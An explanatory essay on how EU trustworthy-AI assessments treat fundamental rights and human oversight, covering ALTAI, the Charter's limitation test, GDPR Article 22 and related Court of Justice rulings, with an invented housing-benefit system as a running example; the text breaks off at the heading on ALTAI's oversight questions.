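# Human Oversight and Fundamental Rights in Trustworthy AI Assessments

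## What fundamental rights and human oversight mean in an AI assessment

An assessment of trustworthy AI is a structured check of an AI system against a list of requirements. An organisation carries out the assessment before using the system, and ideally again whenever the system changes. In European assessments, the organisation has to show, among other things, that the system respects fundamental rights and that people oversee it. Fundamental rights are basic legal entitlements, such as dignity, non-discrimination and an effective remedy before a court. Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and disregard, correct or stop it.

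Lawyers and judges developed the idea of fundamental rights over decades without software in mind. Human oversight concerns how an organisation divides work between its staff and a machine. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), a panel the European Commission set up in June 2018, put the two under one heading in its 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.

### The rights and whom they bind

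"Fundamental rights" is the European Union's term for what most of the world calls human rights. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a July 2020 questionnaire from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, traces them to the EU treaties, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) and international human rights law. The Charter is the most convenient of these for an assessor. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it gathers personal, civic, political, economic and social rights in a single text. Its first 50 articles set out the rights under the titles dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. It became binding with the Treaty of Lisbon on 1 December 2009.

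The European Convention on Human Rights is older than the Charter and binds the members of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and separate from it. The Convention and the Charter overlap a good deal. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, it has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people further. Beyond Europe there are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two United Nations covenants that followed it. Many countries recognise the rights in these texts but do not enforce them equally, as Smuha (2019) points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the Expert Group for the Commission.

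Article 51 of the Charter, reproduced in *General provisions* by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), binds the EU's own institutions in everything they do, but binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". So a person who relies on the Charter against a national authority must show that some other rule of EU law governs the case, as well as that the authority has harmed a Charter right. The European e-Justice Portal's *Scope of application, interpretation and effects of the Charter* uses discrimination as an example. The EU's treaty power to legislate against discrimination does not by itself make the Charter apply, but the directives adopted under that power do, for national rules within their scope.

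Once EU law governs a case, the duty to respect fundamental rights also binds the office handling it. The European e-Justice Portal describes the case of a Mr Stefan, who owned properties flooded by the river Drava. He asked an Austrian authority how the water levels had been managed, and it refused to tell him because disclosure might prejudice the trial of the lock keeper. An EU directive allowed member states to make this exception, but Austria had not written it into its law. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that administrative bodies, as well as legislators and courts, must respect EU fundamental rights within their own competence, and that the authority had to use its discretion consistently with the right to a fair trial. The same duty applies to a municipal benefits office, which is also an administrative body. Entitlement to benefits is largely a matter of national law, but EU law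 regulates how the office processes personal data and, through the AI Act (the EU's 2024 regulation on AI), how it may use certain AI systems. The Charter therefore probably applies to the office's use of such a system even where it does not apply to the size of the benefit. Where the Charter does not apply at all, the Convention and the national constitution still bind the state.

Article 51 does not mention private companies. Their duties come mostly from legislation that applies the rights between private parties, such as the directive on equal treatment in employment. Even public bodies find the boundaries hard to apply. In June 2026 the Commission issued a handbook for officials and legal practitioners. Paquiry reports in *European Commission publishes handbook to facilitate application of Charter* that the handbook goes through all 50 articles with case law and again explains when member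 states are bound.

### Absolute rights and rights that may be limited

Some rights allow no exceptions. legalblog.ie's *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a repost of an official EU summary, gives human dignity and the ban on torture as examples. The exact list is disputed, and some human rights scholars doubt that any right is absolute. Most rights can be limited, provided that the limit passes a test. A court can then send a person to prison, or a tax office can demand to see a payslip, without violating a right.

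The test stands in Article 52 of the Charter, which the European Union (2012) published in its Official Journal. Suppose that a tax office wants a computer to search every taxpayer's bank records for signs of undeclared income. That limits the right to privacy, and the office would have to get past five points:

1. The law must provide for the limit. A manager's decision to run the search is not enough.
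2. The limit must respect the essence of the right. Permanent access to every payment, for any purpose, might leave nothing of privacy in financial matters.
3. The limit must genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. Collecting the tax that people owe would qualify.
4. The limit must be necessary. If the office could find about as much undeclared income by opening only the accounts of people whose returns contradict their employers' reports, it has no need to search everyone's.
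5. The limit must be proportionate. Even if nothing milder works, the recovery of small sums would hardly justify reading the spending of millions of people.

Article 52 puts necessity and proportionality in one sentence, but lawyers usually assess them separately. This helps because a measure can be the only one that works and still restrict a right more than its benefits justify. *Fundamental Rights Compatibility* (2015), published by the Council of the EU, one of the EU's two legislative chambers, turns the test into a sequence of questions for checking draft laws. The order is also useful to AI assessors. The official first establishes exactly what the right contains, using the Charter, its official explanations and the case law, then asks whether the right may be limited at all, and finally whether this particular limit is acceptable.

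The Expert Group carried the distinction over into its Guidelines. After people asked during the public consultation what to do when two principles conflict, the group added a passage on trade-offs. Smuha quotes its reservation that some rights, including human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". An organisation that can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. A finding about an absolute right can therefore end the assessment, while a finding about privacy or property leads the assessor to discuss the system's aims and whether milder means, which may include not using AI, could achieve them.

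### Roles and forms of oversight

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that commissions its own program and runs it under its own name is both. The radiologist the hospital assigns to check the program's readings is an overseer. The patient is an affected person, meaning someone about whom an AI system's output is used, whether or not they use the system themselves.

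In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI uses older terms, calling the affected person a "subject" and the radiologist an "end-user". The distinction matters because parts of the first requirement concern the user's agency, and a program can leave the radiologist entirely free to decide while the patient has no say and doesn't know about the program.

ALTAI contains definitions of three forms of oversight, and all three describe what people are able to do.

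**Human-in-the-loop** oversight is the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. For example, a radiologist has this capability when they confirm or change each reading before it enters the patient's file. The High-Level Expert Group on AI adds in its glossary that such oversight is "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.

**Human-on-the-loop** oversight means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. For example, a bank's program may block a suspicious card payment within a second, too fast for anyone to approve the block. Staff can still set the threshold for blocking beforehand, monitor how many payments the program blocks, and change the threshold when honest customers complain.

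**Human-in-command** oversight is the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. For example, a school board is in command if it allows automated marking for practice tests but forbids it for final examinations.

These three apply to different things: the single decision, the running system, and the choice to have the system at all. They are therefore not grades of strictness. An organisation can have all three at once, and in ALTAI the assessor may tick as many as apply. Having the ability to intervene does not guarantee its use, and a radiologist who can change every reading but never does is still in the loop by definition.

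### How the Expert Group joined rights and oversight

The Expert Group had 52 members, from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, and its rules of procedure called for consensus. It had nine months to produce guidelines on ethics, a subject on which its members were likely to disagree. Smuha describes the decision to start from fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground. The choice was partly practical, because people who share no moral theory can often accept human rights, and a framework based on them is more likely to be accepted outside Europe. Every member eventually signed the text, although each could have written a dissent.

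Basing trustworthy AI on fundamental rights did not at first bring in human oversight. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave trustworthy AI two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The group derived ethical principles from rights, and concrete values from the principles. Its example starts with the right to dignity. Because every human being has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives (the principle of autonomy), and to choose freely they need enough information (the value of informed consent). The group took its five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from AI4People, a research project that had compared earlier ethical codes.

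The draft then listed ten requirements in alphabetical order. Human oversight was the fourth, under the title "Governance of AI Autonomy", and respect for human autonomy was the sixth. In the fourth, "autonomy" meant the machine's independence. A system needs more testing and control the more freely it acts and the more it affects people, and staff must be allowed to depart from its recommendations. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote of systems designed to uphold rights under the sixth requirement, where "autonomy" meant people's freedom to run their own lives. The draft also made one early link between rights and review by people. Its chapter on rights included, as part of the rule of law, a right to "human-centric appeal, review and/or scrutiny" of decisions made by AI systems, but the requirement on oversight did not mention this right.

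More than 500 people and organisations commented over six weeks. One frequent complaint was that the draft mixed up law and ethics, and so might help companies to offer voluntary principles in place of binding rules. The group formed a small legal task force to review the text. Smuha recounts that this led the group to split the first component in two, so that trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. Since then, fundamental rights have appeared in the framework both as enforceable law under "lawful" and as the source of the principles under "ethical". An organisation therefore has to meet the legal and ethical requirements separately, because meeting one set does not satisfy the other.

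The final Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 and are not binding. They contain four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). The principle of doing good, one of the points on which members had argued hardest, was gone. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements that replaced the original ten:

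- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attacks
- privacy and data governance, including the quality of the data
- transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with AI
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including accessibility
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and redress

The first of them merged the two entries on autonomy and had three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

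Under the 2019 wording, AI systems should support people's agency, foster fundamental rights and allow for human oversight. The wording lists these parts without connecting them, so an assessor could find that a system harms no right and that someone can switch it off, but never ask whether rights and oversight are related.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI then had organisations try out the draft questionnaire in the Guidelines from June to December 2019, held fifty in-depth interviews, and issued the revised version as ALTAI on 17 July 2020. In it the group writes that systems should "uphold fundamental rights, which should be underpinned by human oversight". The sensible reading is that a system's respect for rights needs the support of people who watch it and can step in, since the rights themselves do not depend on oversight. A right to equal treatment, for example, rests on the Charter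 and the courts and would exist if nobody supervised any software. On that reading, an assessor can judge oversight by whether it protects people's rights, and a stop button that protects nobody's rights does not meet the requirement.

One clause is limited evidence that the doctrine changed. The European Commission suggests no such change and presents ALTAI as a translation of the Guidelines into a checklist. The ALTAI glossary also describes the aim of oversight more broadly, as preventing harm to human autonomy and other adverse effects. Although the 2020 text ties oversight to rights more closely in its wording, its procedure separates them further. Fundamental rights no longer have their own part within the first requirement. The group moved them to a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines which rights a system may harm and which the organisation should complete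 before it starts the checklist.

### An example: housing benefit

The running example is an invented case in which a city uses an AI system to process applications for housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The system recommends granting or refusing each application, and caseworkers review every recommended refusal.

The city receives 10,000 applications a year, and the system recommends refusing 2,000 of them. Of those 2,000 applicants, 200 were in fact entitled to the benefit. These 200 are the wrong refusals, and they fall very unevenly:

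| Applicants | Applications a year | Wrong refusals | Share of the group's applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born abroad | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| All others | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

People born abroad submit a fifth of the applications but receive three fifths of the system's wrong recommendations to refuse. These figures predate the caseworkers' review, so they do not show how many of the 200 people go without the money, which depends on how many of the errors the caseworkers catch.

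The city is the deployer. The provider is the software company that sold it the system, or the city itself if it had the system built and runs it under its own name. The applicants are the affected persons, and the caseworkers are the overseers. The caseworkers' review of the 2,000 recommended refusals is human-in-the-loop oversight because they can intervene in each one. Real systems of this kind exist. FRA (2025) studied high-risk uses of AI in five areas, including public benefits, where the uses included deciding who is eligible for a disability pension.

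## Why fundamental rights are said to need human oversight

The city in the housing benefit example pays caseworkers to review 2,000 recommended refusals a year. It may do this to catch some of the 200 wrong ones. It may also believe that it owes applicants a decision by a person, even if people make mistakes as often as the software does. And it has to explain its refusals, so it needs someone who understands them. An assessor should find out what the review is for before judging it. If caseworkers correct many errors but never hear from applicants, the review protects well against mistakes but doesn't give applicants a hearing.

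### Catching the harms that remain

The most common argument for oversight is practical. Designers and testers don't find every fault, and a person who watches the system in use may catch those that remain. Article 14 of the AI Act, quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), follows this reasoning. Under the article, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements".

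A person might not notice what the testers missed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects reasons to hope that one would. People may be better at applying ethical and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. For example, a caseworker can learn from a doctor's letter, which the software cannot interpret, that an applicant has no payslips for March because she was in hospital. But the evidence is mixed. In some of the studies the paper cites, operators found a system's errors. In others, they accepted wrong outputs or overrode correct ones. A person and a machine together do not reliably decide better than either would alone.

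Some ways of dividing the work between people and AI systems do better than others. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely.

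The argument from protection therefore holds only where overseers are able to protect people. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions, which apply to the caseworkers as follows:

- **Causal power.** The caseworker can change the outcome. A button that does nothing, or an objection that managers routinely ignore, does not count.
- **Epistemic access.** The caseworker knows enough about the system and the applicant to recognise a wrong refusal and to know what to do about it.
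- **Self-control.** The caseworker can decide freely and stay attentive, which is hard in a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The caseworker wants to prevent wrong refusals, and isn't mainly trying to clear the queue.

An assessor who accepts oversight as protection needs evidence of how many errors the caseworkers catch and how many they add. The caseworkers review 1,800 correct refusals as well as the 200 wrong ones. If they reverse 5% of the correct refusals, 90 people receive money they are not entitled to. That costs the city money, and it may also harm the recipients if the city later demands repayment. But leaving an entitled family without its rent is a different kind of harm, and a single accuracy figure for the review would combine the two kinds of error.

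### A right to a decision by a person

Many people would object to a refusal issued by software even if it were correct. On this view, someone who faces a serious decision is owed the attention of a person who can listen and respond. Langer and colleagues mention Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries that require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. The EU's rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. A 1995 directive contained an earlier version.

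Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When an exception applies, a human may therefore become involved only after the decision is made, and only if the affected person asks.

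Because Article 22 applies only to "solely" automated decisions, an organisation could have a clerk approve every output and claim that the article and its safeguards no longer apply. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in their 2018 guidelines, which say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. National courts have applied a similar test. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

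### What the Court of Justice expects of human review

Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make the reviewer's part more definite.

In the first, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), a Belgian human rights association challenged the national law that implemented an EU directive on air passengers' booking data. Airlines send the data to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people flagged by the automated processing turned out to be false matches on individual review.

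The directive already required staff to review each match. The Court held that reviewers need clear, objective criteria for checking whether the match is sound and whether the processing discriminated. They must document the review, and the authorities must prefer the reviewers' result when it differs from the machine's. The Court also excluded self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. Reviewers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, who could then lose an effective remedy in court. The judgment interprets a security directive and does not govern benefits offices, but it is good evidence of what the Court looks for when the proportionality of mass screening depends partly on human review.

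*SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned decisions in which a person merely follows an automated score. A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

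*SCHUFA* involved two companies, but its reasoning probably also applies to a recommendation that stays within one office. If the city's caseworkers uphold nearly every recommended refusal without examining it, the recommendation is in practice the decision, and the city would need a national law that authorises automation and lays down safeguards. The assessor should also ask about the 8,000 recommendations to grant, which nobody reviews, because Article 22 has no exception for favourable decisions and a grant may be lower than the applicant is due.

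In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

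The Court tied this explanation to the rights in Article 22 because people can hardly express a view on a decision, or contest it, unless they understand it. Reviewers need to understand it too. If the city cannot tell an applicant that her irregular income led to the recommended refusal, its caseworkers probably do not know this either, and they have nothing specific to check.

### The pending change to Article 22

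As of early December 2026, Article 22 still stands as described, but an amendment is pending. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to many digital laws. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR had not yet reached negotiations between the institutions by October (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament should settle its own in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and only then can the two begin to negotiate.

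The main dispute is about contracts. At present, the fact that a human could decide equally well can count against a company's claim that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, that fact would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the new wording to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. The Commission would also replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions.

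The member states have partly accepted the Commission's position. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), from April, restores the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This point appears in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. The draft also preserves the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. In Parliament, a June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

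The change could matter a good deal to lenders and work platforms. It would matter less to the city, which pays benefits under a statute and has no contract with its applicants. According to Turki, a separate amendment could let organisations resist requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A driver who asks how the software judged him so that he can sue might then get no answer.

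### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds no general justification. The first is accuracy across the population, but a machine may well be more accurate than a person. The second is the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, which many human procedures serve badly and an automated one could serve better. The third is the worry that the state would act without proper reasons or without treating people as individuals, but officials also generalise, and nobody can inspect their minds. The fourth is harm to third parties and to society, which regulators can often address without putting a person in charge of each decision.

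Huq would prefer that people have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality. In the narrow sense, calibration means that predicted risks match outcomes. If a system gives a thousand applicants a 20% chance of being ineligible, about 200 should turn out to be ineligible.

This seriously challenges the view that human review is good in itself. In the housing case, a family that loses its home gains little from learning that a person made the mistake. But Huq's alternative still needs people more than it may appear to. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all hold at once. For instance, when two groups differ in how often they are eligible, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for both will generally make errors at different rates in each. Someone has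 to choose which definition the system will meet and defend that choice to the people it disadvantages. An assessor can accept most of Huq's argument about individual decisions and still require human judgement for this choice.

Another reply is based on dignity. An applicant may want to be heard by someone who understands what losing a home is like, whatever the error rate. This supports a right to be heard more than a right to have a human make every decision. An assessor who accepts this reply should check whether applicants can reach a caseworker, because reviewing a file without contacting the applicant does not meet this need.

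### Someone who can give reasons

Whoever limits a right has to justify the limit under the test in Article 52 of the Charter. An AI system's recommendation to refuse does not contain that justification, so the people who chose the system and those who apply it have to supply the reasons. The affected person needs those reasons to challenge the decision.

The city's leaders must justify searching applicants' data and using software to recommend refusals, and a caseworker must be able to explain why a particular applicant gets no money. If the caseworker can only say that the system recommended it, the city has not given a reason, no matter how many people signed the file.

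Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are morally responsible for what happens if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control, and that they are effective if they also have fitting intentions. A caseworker who has no time to read the file, or no power to change the outcome, is therefore poorly placed to protect people's rights and is also the wrong person to blame.

Language models can now write fluent explanations of decisions. These may not describe what actually produced the decision, though people's explanations have the same weakness. But a letter written by software has no one behind it who can consider the applicant's reply, admit a mistake and bear the consequences. This is a strong argument for having a responsible person whom the applicant can reach, but a weaker one for having a person approve each of 10,000 applications beforehand.

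### Green: oversight as an excuse

Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does. Others call for "meaningful" human input.

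Green's first criticism, based on experiments discussed later, is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. His second is that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the human who will check it. This would matter even if overseers were somewhat better than he thinks. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

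Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and approve or reject it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts against badly designed review, and that some designs do better. They can also reply that removing the caseworkers would leave applicants worse off unless the city also removed the software. Neither reply really answers his point about legitimation, which concerns the order in which an agency makes its arguments. His remedy of democratic approval is also weak in one respect, because people born abroad, who receive most of the wrong refusals in the example, may have no vote in the city that approves the system. Such approval can therefore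 add to a rights assessment but cannot replace it.

Still, an assessor can adopt Green's order with little extra work. The assessor first judges the system as if the caseworkers caught none of its errors. If 200 wrong refusals a year, 120 of them for people born abroad, would be indefensible, then the whole case for the system depends on the caseworkers' review, and the city needs strong evidence that the review works.

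### Laux: designing for distrust

Johann Laux has similar doubts in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Overseers may be incompetent or have incentives to do the job badly. Democracies have long had the same problem with officeholders and deal with it through elections, divided powers and courts. Laux proposes designing AI oversight in the same way, with rules that assume the overseer may fail.

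His principles include requiring overseers to justify what they do, giving them mandates that expire, having several people decide together, limiting any one body's powers, and making oversight transparent and open to challenge in court. He also distinguishes cases in which no decision exists until a person acts from cases in which a person can only correct a decision already made. If a refusal takes effect only when a caseworker signs it, the caseworkers' review belongs to the first group. If refusals go out automatically and caseworkers reopen those that applicants dispute, the review is corrective, and a wrong refusal stands unless the applicant complains.

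The city might rotate reviewers, have a second caseworker decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision, and publish how often reviewers depart from the system. These measures cost money and can fail, because two caseworkers with the same training may miss the same errors, and each may check less carefully because they expect the other to catch mistakes. Under Laux's approach, an assessor should find out what happens when caseworkers make a mistake, as well as looking for reasons to trust them, such as a certificate showing that they attended a course.

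### Harms that no overseer can cure

Some harms occur before any overseer sees a case. In the passenger data ruling, reviewing the matches did not protect the great majority of travellers, whom the system never flagged but whose data the state still collected and kept. The Court addressed that separately by limiting how long authorities may keep data on passengers who give no objective grounds for suspicion. Similarly, if the housing system collects more personal information than it needs, even a perfect review of refusals does not undo that interference with privacy.

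Human review can also miss discrimination, because the pattern may show only in the totals and a caseworker who reads one file at a time may never see it. Suppose caseworkers catch half of the wrong refusals in each group. The number falls from 200 to 100, but 60 people born abroad and 40 others still lose money they are due. The error rates are now 3% and 0.5%, so people born abroad are still six times as likely to be wrongly refused. To bring their rate down to 0.5%, caseworkers would have to catch 110 of the 120 errors in that group. It is more realistic to correct the system or stop using it.

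The overseer may even be the source of the harm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In their simulation, releasing defendants by predicted risk could have cut the number in jail by up to 42% without more of those released missing court, and could also have narrowed racial disparities. A rule that works on past records may do worse in a real courtroom, but the result is enough to reject the assumption that adding a person makes a decision fairer. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often buy a system to correct the failings of human experts and then appoint the same experts to oversee it.

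The city's assessor therefore needs to know how often caseworkers wrongly refused people born abroad before the system arrived, and how often they wrongly uphold a refusal now, as well as the software's own error rate. If the caseworkers' old rate was 10%, the software's 6% is an improvement for that group even without review, though it is still six times the rate for everyone else. If the old rate was 2%, the city has introduced a discriminatory system and is relying on caseworkers to correct the system's errors.

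## Answering the assessment list's questions on rights and oversight

The city's assessor can use ALTAI to record what they learn about the caseworkers' review. ALTAI opens with a box of questions on fundamental rights, followed by seven sections, one for each requirement. In *Human Agency and Oversight*, Pratesi and Siebert count nineteen questions in the first section, fourteen on agency and autonomy and five on oversight.

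The High-Level Expert Group on AI advises organisations to answer the questions as a team, which could include developers, data scientists, purchasing officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. Its examples do not include the people affected, so the city would have to decide for itself to invite a tenants' association. The team also needs to write more than yes or no, as *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI tools for hospitals, points out. The article adds that whoever answers the first questions must know how to assess an effect on fundamental rights.

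Whether yes is a favourable answer depends on the question. An organisation hopes to answer yes when the question is whether its system respects children's rights. If the question is whether staff might rely on the system too much, the accurate answer is also yes for almost any system that makes recommendations, and the follow-up question about what the organisation did is more useful. A hasty no to the question about overreliance is therefore as uninformative as a hasty yes to a question about respecting rights.

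### The rights questions that come first

The Expert Group asks organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start the assessment list. The AI Act separately requires some deployers to do one. The box contains four groups of sample questions. In most groups, the team first says whether the system could harm the right, then whether the organisation has processes for noticing and correcting such harm.

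**Discrimination.** The team checks whether the system treats people worse on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability or age. Country of birth is not listed, but it often goes together with ethnic origin, and the list is open-ended. The best evidence is a comparison of error rates between groups. The city's comparison shows that the system wrongly recommends refusal for 6% of applicants born abroad and 1% of everyone else, so it may well discriminate. It is not enough to answer that the software never receives applicants' country of birth, because it may still receive foreign payslips or a short address history, which can have the same effect.

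Some organisations cannot make the comparison. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a European project on Parkinson's disease in which data protection law and ethics review barred or discouraged the team from collecting data on race, ethnicity and social background, which limited how closely the team could check for bias. A team in this position should write in its answer that it does not know.

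**Children.** The team considers whether the system respects children's rights and takes their best interests into account. Children live in the homes that housing benefit pays for, so answering yes only because children do not apply for it would be inadequate. Better evidence would be a count of refused households with children, and a rule that a caseworker must find out where the children would live before confirming a refusal.

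**Personal data.** The team considers compliance with the GDPR, security measures, and whether the organisation has a way to decide if it needs a data protection impact assessment, the analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights*, the web version of the box, is broader and covers the right to privacy as a whole. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists evidence that an organisation could show, including the completed impact assessment, the involvement of its data protection officer, and its procedures for encrypting or anonymising data. A certificate that the supplier complies with the GDPR would not be enough to justify answering yes, because the city would still have to explain why it needs, say, six months of an applicant's bank statements.

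**Expression and assembly.** The team considers whether the system respects freedom of expression and assembly. In the web version, the follow-up question is whether the system could limit someone's freedom to express an opinion openly, join a peaceful demonstration or join a union. In the printed version, it is whether the organisation has processes for monitoring and correcting infringements. "Not applicable" may be the right answer for a benefits office, but the team can know this only after going through the data the system takes in. Bank statements, for example, can show union dues and donations to a political party, and applicants who know that the city's software reads their statements may stop making these payments.

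The Expert Group offers these four groups as examples, and they leave out rights that matter a great deal to the city's applicants. The Charter also recognises a right to social and housing assistance and guarantees an effective remedy before a court. A team that treated the box as a complete list could finish it without considering whether a family can challenge a refusal before losing its home.

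### Confusion, over-reliance and manipulation

The fourteen questions on agency and autonomy are about how a system affects people's thinking and choices. Several cover both end-users (the caseworkers, in the city's case) and affected persons.

The first few questions are about whether people know that a decision or piece of advice came from an algorithm, and whether they know when they are dealing with a machine. The city could show the wording of its refusal letter and the results of asking a few applicants what they understood from it. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a thin answer. In its case study of software that reads X-rays, it treats the whole requirement on agency and oversight as met because the interface tells the specialists that AI is in use. That answers one or two of the nineteen questions, and only for the specialists.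 The study was otherwise careful. It measured the specialists' trust in the system and found it too low, and the system went back for more work.

The team must next address over-reliance by saying whether end-users could come to depend on the system too much and what procedures prevent it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a trial at a Whirlpool factory of a voice assistant that guided workers through complex tasks. The workers liked it, but in workshops and interviews some worried that new operators would become passive because the system always suggested what to do, and would never learn to work without it. The city could check for over-reliance by interviewing its caseworkers in the same way and counting how often they depart from the recommendation. A line in the manual telling them to use their own judgement would not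 be an adequate answer.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) presents software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. In its ALTAI assessment, agency and oversight scored lowest of the seven requirements, at 3.66. The developers responded with a disclaimer that affirms their respect for human autonomy, but it gives users no new way to question or correct an estimate.

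The team also has to consider other unintended interference with people's decisions. For instance, if the city's software shows recommended refusals in red and sorts them to the top of the screen, caseworkers may read those files expecting to find something wrong. Watching a few caseworkers at work would give the team reasonable evidence of whether this happens.

The last questions in this part, on simulated social contact, attachment, addiction and manipulation, suit a companion chatbot better than benefits software. They would become relevant if the city added a chatbot to help people fill in the form. The chatbot could discourage hesitant applicants from applying, even if no one intended it to. The city could check for this by reading a sample of conversations and comparing how many people give up with and without the chatbot.

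### The five questions on oversight

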